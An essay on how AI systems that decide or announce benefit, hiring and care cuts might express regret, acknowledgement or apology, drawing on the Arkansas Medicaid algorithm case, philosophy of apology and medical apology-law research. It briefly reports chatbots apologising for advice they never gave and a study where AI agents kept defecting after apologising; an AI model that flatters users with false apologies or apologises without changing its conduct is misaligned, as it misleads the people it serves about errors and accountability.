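# How an AI should speak when its decision harms someone: regret, acknowledgement and honesty about feeling

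## What can an AI say when its decision costs someone something?

Public agencies and companies use software to decide who gets a benefit, a job, a loan or an insurance payment, and some now also use it to write to the people concerned. An adverse decision takes something from a person or refuses them something they sought. Whoever announces it can state only the result, or can also give reasons, describe the harm, offer sympathy or apologise. Doctors, judges and civil servants face the same choice, but an AI system has a further difficulty because "I'm sorry" ordinarily conveys that the speaker feels something, and nobody has shown that an AI feels sorrow when it turns down a claim.

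### The Arkansas home-care cuts

Arkansas has a programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, that pays carers to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and set their weekly hours of care. In January of that year, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours. According to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the department, the nurse still asked each person more than 280 questions, but software then sorted them into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. The algorithm was a set of rules about 16 pages long and could not write sentences.

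Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, went from 46 hours of care a week to 35 in the February 2016 assessments. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 to 32. Both kept their old hours while they appealed, according to Andy Davis's newspaper report *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Recipients who later sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's summary of the state's appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

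The number of people who lost hours is less certain. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2016) reported a court filing in which the department counted 2,643 reassessments between January and May. Hours stayed the same or rose in 53 per cent of them, which leaves roughly 1,240 cuts. Legal Aid's figure of about 4,000 people seems to come from applying the remaining 47 per cent to all of the roughly 8,000 people in the programme.

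The people who lost hours learned little about why. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, recalls that nurses told them the computer had made the cut. The department later mailed them a "Notice of Action", a new care plan and an 18-page assessment report. It would have struggled to explain the cuts better, because the division's director and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it. Legal Aid says the department also admitted that it had lost the data behind each group's hours.

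In November 2016, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected Jacobs's claim that the programme had no ascertainable standards but ruled for her on notice. The department could not reduce her hours until it had adequately told her why. The wording of notices was still in dispute in 2023, when the department settled a suit over home-care cuts. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) announced that the department had agreed to change what it sends recipients and to give them 35 days to appeal instead of 30.

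### Who decides and who speaks

In Arkansas, software made the decisions and people communicated them. Newer systems can do either or both, so it helps to separate three roles. An AI is the decider when its output settles what the person gets, a messenger when it delivers a decision that a human made, and a ghostwriter when it drafts words that a human sends as their own.

The meaning of "I'm sorry" depends on the AI's role. When an AI ghostwrites a letter, the sorrow is attributed to the official who signs it, who may well feel it. When a chatbot only delivers a decision, its "I'm sorry" is about a choice it had no part in, much like a receptionist's. When the AI that made the decision writes the letter itself, the "I" doesn't refer to a human. The deploying organisation, meaning the company or public body that uses the AI, still answers for the decision.

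Outsiders often cannot tell which role the software has played. The American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman, concerns a promotion at the software company Intuit. In 2024 Intuit had her record answers on a video-interview platform from HireVue, a firm whose tools can transcribe and score what applicants say. On 13 August she received an automated rejection saying that Intuit had "decided to move forward with other candidates". Six weeks later she received emailed advice to give more concise answers, show more confidence and "practice active listening". D.K. told the ACLU of Oklahoma that the feedback was "devastating".

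She alleges that HireVue's automated analysis produced the email, citing its return address and generic language. The complaint does not establish whether software or a person picked the successful candidates. If she is right about the email, software generated advice telling a deaf woman to listen better, and nobody corrected it before it reached her.

Press accounts can also blur who did what. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported on a San Francisco shop whose AI manager, Luna, was built on Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* gives more detail. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while a worker kept arriving late. Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting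 ways, and humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. It would therefore have been inaccurate for Luna to tell the worker, "I have decided to let you go."

Hiring at a café run by a similar system came closer to having one AI both reject applicants and talk to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, held the phone interviews and made the offers by itself. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) presents a prototype designed to combine the two roles. One AI agent scores an applicant against a job, another suggests improvements, and a third settles their disagreements and justifies the outcome to the applicant. The 20 job seekers who tried it rated it fairer and more trustworthy than ordinary recruitment, though no real job depended on the outcome.

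### Justified and wrongful losses

In an invented case, a public agency uses an AI system to review home-care awards, set the hours and write the decision letters. The system cuts one woman's home help from 20 hours a week to 12. She loses her evening visits, when an aide helps her wash and get to bed.

Suppose the agency's rules are fair, and it pays for evening help only when a person cannot manage alone. If she has recovered from a hip operation and can manage, the cut is a justified loss, meaning one that a correct decision under fair rules imposes. She is still worse off, because getting to bed will take her an hour and nobody will be in the house if she falls. If she cannot manage and the system has overlooked her diabetes, the cut is a wrongful loss, meaning one that comes from an error or an unfair rule.

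The second version is close to what happened in Arkansas. *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (The Markup, 2020) reports that a software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. Advocates discovered the mistake only through the lawsuit. According to Legal Aid, the department's software and the founder of the classification system got different results for the same client during the federal trial.

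An apology for a wrong makes sense only if there was a wrong. Apologizing this way for a justified loss would mislead the woman, who could reasonably conclude that the agency had made a mistake and owed her the eight hours back. But an agency that sends out a mistaken decision nearly always thinks it is correct, so the letter looks like any other. This is a reason to be careful with any wording, however kind, that presents the matter as closed.

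### The range of sentences

The table gives examples of what the system could write to the woman, from the least committal sentence to a full apology. The last row is a separate case. The apology is for the version in which the system overlooked her diabetes.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Claim about the world | What it conveys about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare result | "Your home help will be 12 hours a week." | The award has changed. | Nothing |
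| Reasons | "Your assessment records that you can now get to bed without help." | This finding led to the cut. | Nothing about feeling |
| Acknowledgement of harm | "You will lose your evening visits, and you will be alone at bedtime." | She loses this, and it matters to her for this reason. | Nothing about feeling |
| Sympathy statement | "I'm sorry you are facing this." | Something bad is happening to her. | Sorrow, without responsibility |
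| Expression of regret | "I regret cutting your hours." | The speaker's own act harmed her. | A wish that it had been otherwise |
| Full apology | "I was wrong to cut your hours, and I apologise." | The speaker wronged her. | Responsibility and remorse |
| Stakes disclosure | "I am an AI, and I will not live with the results of this decision." | The cost falls on her alone. | No share in the consequences |

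Giving reasons is riskier than it seems. "Your assessment records that you can get to bed without help" may accurately describe the assessment but be false as an explanation, if the software arrived at 12 hours some other way. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any result. *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how it had calculated them. A plausible reason attached to one of those scores would deserve no trust.

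Acknowledgement of harm is easy to confuse with sympathy, because a considerate person usually offers both at once. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologising machines, pull them apart. They list twelve components of an apology and illustrate each with a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book. When the waiter tells her that he has damaged the book and disrupted her reading, they call it affirmation, which means showing awareness of the problem and its impact. When he adds that he feels "truly awful", they count that separately, as regret. An AI could write the waiter's first remark without writing the second. (Whether it could give a real apology at all depends on further conditions, such as being able to take responsibility.)

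In a stakes disclosure, the AI also talks about itself, but to deny that the decision affects it. The weaker form, "I will not live with the results", is plainly true of a program that receives no home care. The stronger form, "I feel nothing about this", is a claim about the system's inner workings and needs evidence just as "I feel sorry" does.

### Assertions, expressives and sincerity

Two philosophers of language supplied the distinction that the right-hand column relies on. J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), observed that people often use a sentence to perform an act rather than describe one. When someone says "I apologise" in the right setting, they are apologising. John Searle later sorted such acts by their purpose. In an assertion, such as "your hours fall to 12", the speaker presents something as true, and the listener can check it. In what Searle called an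 expressive, such as thanks, congratulations, condolences or an apology, the speaker conveys an attitude to something both people already take for granted. When a man apologises to a stranger for treading on her foot, they both know that he did it, so she could reply "You don't mean it", but "That's false" would be odd.

An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it. An expressive is sincere if the speaker has the attitude it expresses, such as gratitude for "thank you" and sorrow or remorse for "I'm sorry". A speaker who is insincere still performs the act. Austin held that a promise made with no intention of keeping it is still a promise, though an abuse of the practice. Searle held that a person who apologises expresses regret whether or not they have any.

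If an AI feels no sorrow, "I'm sorry about your evening visits" is insincere but contains no false statement. "I feel terrible about your evening visits" reports a feeling, so it would be false. A designer who bans only the second sentence still allows the AI to be insincere.

Official regret often comes in stock phrases such as "we regret to inform you", which seem unlikely to mislead anyone about feeling because few readers take them as a sign of it. The risk grows as the wording becomes more personal, and language models easily write very personal prose.

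Acknowledging harm avoids this difficulty because an acknowledgement is an assertion. The woman can judge whether it is true without settling the dispute over whether an AI can believe anything, because she knows whether she is losing her evening visits and whether she will be alone at bedtime.

### Coldness and performed feeling

A message is cold when it leaves out the person and what she loses, as the automated rejection D.K. received did. Long or friendly messages can have the same fault. The Arkansas department sent people 18 pages of assessment and still failed to tell them why their hours had fallen. The later email to D.K. was full of encouragement, but it hurt her because its advice took no account of who she was. The four job seekers who helped Bhattacharya and Verbert design their prototype had similar complaints. One found the lack of meaningful feedback the most frustrating part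 of being turned down, and another said ChatGPT was too positive. Four people cannot represent job seekers in general, but these four wanted specific information, including the unwelcome kind.

The opposite mistake is performed feeling, which is emotional wording that presents the speaker as having a feeling it lacks or has no grounds to report. "It breaks my heart to write this" would be performed feeling if the agency's system sent it to the woman. It would turn her attention from her evenings to the writer's state and take up room that could have gone to the reasons for the cut. Even if the system might have the feeling, the wording is still at fault when neither the system nor the agency has any basis for reporting it.

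An AI can also sound cold when it speaks plainly about being a machine. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that when a job applicant asked Luna why its camera was off during a video interview, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face." The answer was accurate and even rather funny. But if the letter to the woman included a line such as "I have no feelings about your care", it could seem indifferent to her, and the agency would be asserting something it may not know.

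## What makes an apology real, and can an AI give one?

If the agency's software overlooked the woman's diabetes, somebody owes her an apology. The software could write one in seconds and get every fact right, but whether the text would be a real apology depends on what an apology requires besides the words.

### Smith's twelve features

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), Nick Smith, a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, listed twelve features of a "categorical apology", the weightiest kind one person can give another. The table groups these features and applies them to the wrongful version of the woman's case. "AI" marks a feature the system could meet by itself, "organisation" marks one that only the agency could meet, and "in doubt" marks one that depends on what an AI can value, intend or feel.

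| Group | Feature | Who could meet it | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Gives an accurate account of what happened | AI | It can write that the assessment missed her diabetes, if it has the true record. |
| Facts | Names each harm | AI | The lost visits and the weeks of managing alone are separate harms. |
| Responsibility and standing | Accepts blame | Organisation | The agency chose the system and answers for its errors. |
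| Responsibility and standing | Comes from the party to blame | Organisation | The system caused the error, but it is doubtful that software can be to blame. |
| Moral recognition | Identifies the principle broken | AI | People who cannot manage alone should get help. |
| Moral recognition | Shares that principle | In doubt | Stating a principle is easier than holding it. |
| Moral recognition | Recognises the victim as a moral agent | In doubt | It can invite her to reply, which may not amount to respect. |
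| Moral recognition | Reaches the victim | AI | It can send the letter. |
| Reform | Commits to reform and redress | Organisation | The agency can restore her hours and have the software fixed. |
| Intention and emotion | Regrets the act unconditionally | In doubt | It would have to wish the cut undone. |
| Intention and emotion | Has the right intentions | In doubt | It would have to mean the apology, and not just follow an instruction. |
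| Intention and emotion | Has fitting emotions | In doubt | These would include guilt and sympathy. |

Few human apologies would have all twelve. Smith treats the list as a benchmark, and in *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies in Criminal Contexts* (2017) he adds that lesser apologies can still mean something. According to a review of his later book *Justice Through Apologies* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reduces the list to four demands: the wrongdoer should explain in detail what happened, accept blame, compensate the victim and not do it again. An AI acting alone could be relied on for the explanation at most.

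Smith prefers "accepting blame" to "accepting responsibility", because a maintenance worker can take responsibility for cleaning up somebody else's mess. An AI can take responsibility in this sense. It could reopen the woman's file, add her diabetes and recalculate her hours within minutes. She would be glad of that, but she still wouldn't know who was to blame for leaving it out.

He also rules out apology by proxy, because a lawyer cannot feel guilty for a client or do the client's community service. But translating an offender's words, or helping a disabled offender express them, need not make the apology worth less. An AI ghostwriter could be like the translator, provided the official who signs the letter means what it says. Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, is more doubtful about apologies between partners.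 He thinks ChatGPT's help may benefit the relationship, but that the result falls short of one person authentically addressing another. This concern does not apply to a benefits agency, which has no intimate relationship with the people it writes to.

Feeling counts for less on Smith's list than one might expect. He warns courts not to look for an apology's meaning in "emotional amplifiers" such as "so very very deeply sorry", and he notes that a distraught offender may have accepted no blame and changed nothing. So even if an AI could feel guilt and apologized to the woman, whoever is responsible would still not have accepted blame, and she would still be without her eight hours.

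### The case against chatbot apologies

By Smith's standard, a chatbot's apology is a poor one. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) go further in *Chatbot apologies*, arguing that however well such an apology fits the occasion, it is never more than rote, like the recording a bank plays to callers on hold. In one of their examples, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to "help make things right", but it had to ask what the answer had been about.

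Many philosophers think that a sincere assertion requires a belief and an intention to communicate it. If chatbots have neither, they cannot assert anything, and so cannot apologise. Magnus and colleagues are sympathetic to this view but don't rely on it, because other philosophers think that language models probably have something like beliefs. Their own argument is that even if a chatbot can assert things, an apology is an act of the kind Austin described, like an umpire's call. A spectator who shouts "Out!" may be right about the ball, but the batsman stays in because the spectator has no authority to make the call. An AI could likewise be right about everything that happened to the woman and still lack the agency and standing to apologise for it.

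People apologise for what they themselves did, so they need first-person beliefs, meaning beliefs about themselves as themselves. Someone who hears another person say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry and doesn't start believing "I am angry". A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person sentences, but Magnus and colleagues argue that echoing those sentences cannot give it first-person beliefs.

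Apologies repair relationships, and a person who accepts one treats the apologiser as morally accountable and able to commit to behaving differently. According to Magnus and colleagues, chatbots cannot make plans or cultivate long relationships, and many lose the exchange when the user closes the window. Even if a chatbot does better next time, its apology did not necessarily express a decision to change.

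Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is baseless. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger reproached ChatGPT for urging a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, and it apologised even though it had never given that advice.

A defender of chatbots could reply that people need not take the apology literally. Some philosophers say something similar about a chatbot's factual sentences, calling them "quasi-assertions", which users treat as if somebody had asserted them. Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument and compare it to finding stars by looking for Orion's belt. The pretence helps people find real stars without requiring them to believe there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, a user who treats "the pharmacy closes at six" as an assertion can learn when the pharmacy closes.

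They deny that "quasi-apology" works like this. If the woman pretends that the software is sorry, she only imagines something about the software and learns nothing about her care or her rights.

They do concede that a chatbot's apologies would carry information if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. The woman could then infer from a profuse apology that her assessment contained a serious error and that she should ask for her hours back. But the sentence "Your assessment contained a serious error" would convey this more clearly, without requiring her to pretend anything. So the concession gives the agency a reason to report errors accurately, but only a weak reason to have its software apologise for them.

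### Agents with memory and plans

Magnus and colleagues quote conversations mostly from late 2024. They acknowledge that better chatbots already let earlier exchanges guide later ones, and agents of 2026 do more. For example, Luna, the San Francisco shop's AI manager, wrote an attendance policy for staff to follow later. The premise that an AI has no memory or plans fits such an agent badly.

The premise about first-person beliefs also looks weaker for an agent that keeps a log of its actions. Copying the word "I" from training text may not produce beliefs about oneself, but this agent could write "I set your hours at 12" because the log shows that it made the decision and not a nurse. Philosophers can still deny that this is a genuine first-person belief, but the argument about copying doesn't rule it out, because the agent is doing more than copying.

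However, Luna then lost track of its own policy, and a person who forgot their resolutions like that would be bad at keeping promises.

Even an agent with a good memory may apologise without changing what it does next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined pairs of language-model agents that could cooperate or defect, send each other apologies and attach payments. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, payment often coincided with mutual cooperation. But across the models, neither payment nor cooperative language was consistently tied to better behaviour, and in some exchanges both agents kept defecting after an apology and a payment. The evidence is indirect, because these agents were dealing with each other and not with a person who had lost her care, but it counts against taking a well-worded apology as a sign that an agent will act differently.

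Smith is equally wary of human offenders. He wants courts to look at how an offender behaves over a long period, and he gives little credit to someone who has promised to reform before and failed. An AI system could in principle do better than a person here, because software that has been corrected to count diabetes isn't subject to the temptation to relapse. But the agency or its vendor has to make and test the correction, and a later update could bring the fault back, so only they can sensibly promise the woman that it won't happen again.

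Magnus and colleagues base the remaining premise, about accountability, largely on chatbots' lack of beliefs, intentions and plans, so it loses some support as agents improve. But the woman also needs to be able to hold somebody to the apology, by demanding her hours back and taking the matter further if nothing happens. Better memory would not make an agent accountable in that way. An agent with a budget could pay her, but it would be spending the agency's money with the agency's permission, and it would lose nothing if she refused to forgive it. Accountability depends on institutions as well as minds, and a society might one day make AI systems answerable in their own right, with assets to pay from. The premise still holds for the agents of 2026, and it is the best reason to doubt that they can apologise for a serious wrong.

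### Apology as taking a stance

The accountability objection would apply even to an AI that felt remorse. An apology also may not require the speaker to feel remorse while giving it. In *The Apologetic Stance*, Helmreich (2015) imagines that Jack betrays Jill by revealing her secret. When Jill questions him, he answers truthfully that he did it, that it was wrong, that he regrets it and that he won't do it again. He has given her all the information an apology could contain, but he still hasn't apologised.

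Helmreich also doubts that Jack needs to show his regret as well as report it. He describes a man who waits outside an office to apologise to someone he has wronged. When the victim appears, the man notices that he feels no pang of regret just then. He is still convinced that he did wrong and owes an apology, and it would be odd to tell him to go home until the feeling came back.

On Helmreich's account, Jack has failed to take a stance. A wrongdoer who carries on as before treats the victim as someone it was acceptable to wrong. Compensation doesn't fully correct this, because the wrongdoer could pay and still act as though wronging her were fine at that price. In an apology, the wrongdoer offers whatever repair they can, admits that it isn't enough and asks the victim to accept it anyway. The apology also gives the victim a right to hold the wrongdoer to it. If Jack later boasted about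 revealing the secret, Jill could object that he had apologised. He is sincere if he accepts that he owes her more than he can repay, is disposed to act accordingly and commits to continuing to do so.

This makes an AI's apology somewhat more plausible, since people can observe how a system treats someone afterwards but not whether it feels remorse. But Helmreich requires more than good behaviour. In his sense, accepting that one owes a debt means valuing what the victim has lost, and valuing involves wanting. He thinks a human could hardly do this without feeling anything, though he adds in a footnote that countries and corporations may be different.

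If he is right, the agency can more plausibly apologise than its software can, because it has money and lasting policies and can make binding commitments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* similarly holds that group apologies should be judged by the changes and compensation that follow, not by the speaker's emotions.

*Whose Wrong Is It Anyway?* (Holder, 2017) argues that an official apology succeeds only if the person giving it is in the right position to do so and is clearly speaking as a public official. "We made an error in your assessment and have restored your 20 hours", signed by the official responsible, could pass that test even if software drafted it, but "I'm so sorry about the mix-up!", signed by a virtual assistant, would fail. *Just Apologies* (Smith, 2013) warns that individual wrongdoers can use a group's apology to obscure their own blame. They could use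 a chatbot's apology in the same way, and more easily, because the woman might never learn that any person was involved.

### What a right decision can leave owing

Now suppose the woman has recovered from her hip operation and the cut was correct. A full apology would then mislead her. It would also be insincere by Smith's standard, because someone who regrets an act in his sense believes it was a mistake and wishes it undone. He contrasts this with a person who still endorses the act but feels sympathy for those it hurt. The agency is in the second position because it would make the same decision again.

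The agency may still owe her something. The philosopher Bernard Williams explored a related idea with the example of a lorry driver who kills a child. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) retells the case with a driver who is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. He has done nothing wrong, but most people would expect him to feel worse than a bystander and would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams called this feeling agent-regret.

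*Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* (Wojtowicz, 2022) distinguishes agent-regret from ordinary regret and guilt. When a driver kills a child through no fault of his own, a bystander regrets that the child died, whereas the driver regrets that he killed the child. Guilt would be a mistake, because it is for wrongdoing. Agent-regret also has everyday forms, as when someone knocks over a stranger's pint through no fault of their own and buys them another. Some philosophers would go further. John Gardner's *Wrongs and Faults* describes tragedy, with Oedipus as an extreme case, as moral failure that can occur without any moral failing. On such a view, even a blameless person might have something to answer for.

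The lorry driver is an imperfect model for an adverse decision because he hit someone by accident, whereas the agency meant to cut the woman's hours. Williams's earlier paper *Ethical Consistency* (1965) is closer to her case. He argued there that when two obligations conflict and a person rightly acts on one, the other does not simply disappear. A doctor who misses her daughter's recital to treat an emergency makes the right choice, but she still needs to explain her absence and make it up to her daughter.

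Whether the woman's case is like this depends on whether she had a claim that the agency set aside. If the agency would help her to bed were it not for other people's greater needs, the reason for helping her still has some force after the decision. If the programme exists only for people who cannot manage, one could argue that her claim ended when she recovered and that she is owed only an explanation. Even then, the agency has a reason to give her notice and time to adjust, because she had arranged her evenings around the aide's visits.

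In Wojtowicz's main example, from a *New Yorker* article, a woman named Patricia hit and killed a motorcyclist after the sun blinded her. Friends kept telling her it was just an accident, which angered her because she had been the one driving. Wojtowicz assumes for his argument that she was blameless, but he thinks such reassurance can go wrong by treating a person's act as a mere event. The Arkansas nurses did something similar when they told people that the computer had cut their hours. Even when a decision is correct, the person it harms can reasonably expect to be told who made it.

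He also suggests that a blameless person can explain to the one they harmed what happened and their part in it, and try to make up for the particular loss. Someone who accidentally breaks a friend's fishing rod could mend it, or take the friend hiking if the point of fishing was to be outdoors. For the woman, the equivalent might be a fall alarm, or evening visits that taper off over two months.

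Jordan MacKenzie, whose argument Wojtowicz discusses, proposes that the blameless person should accept blame anyway. MacKenzie thinks the child's parents may cope better if they have somebody to resent and later forgive, and that the driver can help by playing the "bad guy". The driver's willingness means something because he suffers for it, whereas the woman could shout at an AI without hurting anyone. If the software took the blame, this would draw her anger away from the people who wrote the rules, and the agency would lose nothing. Wojtowicz objects even in the driver's case, because playing the part treats an innocent person as a wrongdoer and may deepen the parents' hatred. If an AI accepted blame, it would also mislead the woman, as a full apology would.

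An AI that made the decision could truthfully write: "This system set your hours at 12 under the agency's rules. You will lose your evening visits and be alone at bedtime. The agency has checked the decision and stands by it. Your visits will continue twice a week until the end of June." The woman can check each of these statements. "I had no choice" would be misleading, because the agency chose the rules and could change them.

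She should also be able to reply. Dishaw (2024), in *Moral Understanding Between You and Me*, treats justifying an action to someone, like apologising for a wrong, as a way for two people to reach a moral understanding together. The woman may know something about her nights that the assessment missed. If nobody at the agency reads her reply, she has received an explanation but had no part in reaching an understanding. The AI can invite her to write back, but the agency has to make sure that someone who can change the decision reads her reply.

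## What has research on apologies in medicine and law found?

Hospitals have long had to decide what to tell people they have harmed, and researchers have studied the effects through surveys, insurance records and experiments. Nearly all of this work concerns medical errors, so it is most relevant to the version of the woman's case in which the software overlooked her diabetes. Much of it counts lawsuits and payments, which are better evidence of how an apology affects the hospital than of how it affects the patient.

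### What patients want after an error

Mazor and colleagues surveyed 1,500 members of US health plans about medical errors. Shannon, Espin and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure*, report that 98.8 per cent wanted to hear about an error as soon as somebody discovered it, 98.7 per cent wanted to learn what would be done to prevent similar errors, and 97.1 per cent wanted a full explanation. Ninety per cent wanted to hear the news in person, and 87.6 per cent, the smallest share of the five, wanted an apology. Respondents could agree to every item, so the survey doesn't show whether they would choose an apology or an explanation if they could have only one.

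*Recognition of medical error* (Miziara and Miziara, 2025) gives a similar list. Patients want their doctor to tell them four things: that an error happened, what it was, why it happened and what will prevent another one. They also want an apology.

Patients who don't get this information sometimes sue to obtain it. According to *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021), a review of the evidence, a bad outcome alone seldom makes a patient sue. Patients are more likely to sue if the doctor seems insensitive or unavailable, or if they suspect somebody is hiding something. Some also sue to protect other patients from the same error.

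In a 2007 survey that the review describes, 95 per cent of 338 US physicians felt obliged to tell patients about a harmful error, but only 41 per cent had ever disclosed a minor error and 5 per cent a major one. Some of them may never have made a major error, so these figures probably overstate the gap between what physicians think they should do and what they do.

In *Does Sorry Work?*, the economists Ho and Liu (2011) cite a survey of hospital risk managers, whose job includes limiting legal exposure. After a mistake, 92 per cent would give an explanation and 68 per cent would include an apology, but only 33 per cent would accept responsibility.

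### Communication-and-resolution programmes

Some US hospitals have tried to make disclosure routine through communication-and-resolution programmes, in which the hospital tells patients about harm, investigates it and offers redress without waiting for a lawsuit. Such a programme could respond to a case like one of the invented ones that Shannon and colleagues used in their research, in which a doctor writes "7U" for seven units of insulin, a nurse reads it as 70, and the patient falls unconscious and spends the night in intensive care.

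1. Staff report the overdose at once, before the patient complains.
2. A doctor and a nurse tell her what they know so far, apologise, and keep her informed as they learn more.
3. The hospital investigates and changes its procedures, for example by requiring doctors to write "units" in full.
4. The hospital supports the patient and her family, and also the doctor and nurse.
5. If the hospital was at fault, it offers compensation, which might include cancelling the bill for her extra days.

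The University of Michigan's programme, which began in 2001, is the best known. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues, 2017) summarises a study of 1,131 claims from before and after its introduction. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospital's monthly liability costs fell by about 59 per cent. The estimate for claims is rather imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 5 to a 56 per cent reduction. The fall in lawsuits is clearer, with an interval from 42 to 78 per cent.

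A before-and-after study can't establish that the programme caused these changes. There was no comparison hospital, and Michigan had been reforming its malpractice law since 1994 by capping damages, making patients give six months' notice before suing and setting new rules for expert witnesses. Ho and Liu add that the hospitals that pioneer such programmes are unusual. They often have a charismatic administrator who is changing other things too, so a hospital that copied the programme might see a smaller effect.

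Later evaluations are mostly encouraging. A programme in Tennessee also reported fewer claims, lower legal costs and faster resolution, according to *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice*. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a rapid review, lists four studies that measured claims. Three found a reduction and one found no clear reduction, but the review counts apology laws as part of these programmes, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Miziara and Miziara describe a study by Painter and colleagues that covered nearly 1.6 million patients, 15,028 disclosures of serious events and 1,302 malpractice claims. Disclosure was not associated with an overall increase in claims. This is weaker than evidence of a reduction, but it counts against the old fear that disclosure leads to many more lawsuits.

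The hospitals' motives are mixed. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, present the programmes as a way to make care safer, because investigators can look for the cause of harm without waiting years for a court case to end. *Patients at the centre after a health care incident*, a review of hospital strategies, suggests that hospitals also want to avoid lawsuits. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that 25 years of effort have shown how difficult it is to turn the principle of disclosure into reliable practice.

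### Apology laws

Defence lawyers and insurers traditionally advised doctors to keep quiet after an error, partly because a patient could use an apology as evidence in court. Apology laws make some statements inadmissible. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, and by October 2020, 39 states and the District of Columbia had one.

Apology laws differ in what they protect. Most states protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened". A minority also protect explanations and admissions, such as "I'm sorry I hurt you by giving you the wrong medication" (both examples are from Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020, *Apology laws and malpractice liability*). Under a sympathy-only law, a patient's lawyer could still tell the court that the doctor had admitted giving the wrong drug.

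*The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* counts nine states that protect admissions, including Arizona, whose law explicitly covers statements of "responsibility" and "liability". Other laws are vaguer, such as Ohio's, which protects an "apology". In the Ohio case *Stewart v. Vivian*, a man sued a psychiatrist after his wife died by suicide in hospital. The psychiatrist testified that he had said he was "sorry this has happened", while the husband remembered no apology or sympathy. The court took "apology" to include an admission of error, although an earlier decision had read the law as covering sympathy only.

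Lawmakers hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. Ho and Liu set out the reasoning in a simple model. A patient who takes a doctor to trial can expect to gain

J(h, a) − c − ψ(a)

where J is the expected award, h is the patient's health after treatment, c is the patient's legal costs and ψ is the psychological cost of going to trial against the doctor. The value of a is 1 if the doctor apologised and 0 if not. Without an apology law, an apology raises J because the patient can use it as evidence, but it also raises ψ because it is harder to fight somebody who has apologised. The law makes J(h, 1) equal to J(h, 0), so only the second effect remains. Doctors then have more reason to apologise, and patients have less reason to go to court.

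This assumes that patients know as much as doctors about what went wrong. If they don't, an apology may alert a patient to an error she hadn't suspected. Patients may also value apologies less once the law has made them safer for doctors.

### Why two studies of apology laws disagree

In *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu used a national database of malpractice payments to compare how payments changed in states that passed a law and states that didn't. The laws reduced the average payment by $32,342, or 12.8 per cent. In a companion paper, they estimated that cases with the most severe injuries settled 19 to 20 per cent faster.

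McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found nearly the opposite. According to *"Sorry" is never enough* (2019), a summary on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, for physicians who don't perform surgery, apology laws raised both the risk of a lawsuit and the average payout, but they had no such effect for surgeons.

| | Ho and Liu | McMichael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 234,826 payments on behalf of US health practitioners, including dentists | Claims against about 90 per cent of US physicians in one undisclosed specialty |
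| Claims that ended without payment | Left out | Included |
| Laws covered | Sympathy-only laws and laws that protect admissions | Sympathy-only laws |
| Effect on payments | 12.8 per cent lower on average | Higher, mainly for non-surgeons |

The difference in records is probably the main reason the findings differ. Ho and Liu's records left out lawsuits that the doctor won or the patient dropped, so they would have had difficulty detecting a rise in unsuccessful lawsuits. McMichael and colleagues' records included such cases, but only in one specialty, which may not be typical. The difference in laws is a less convincing explanation, because Ho and Liu compared the two kinds of law in their own data and found no significant difference. Neither team knew which doctors had apologised. Both measured what happened after a state changed its law and had to assume that doctors then changed what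 they said.

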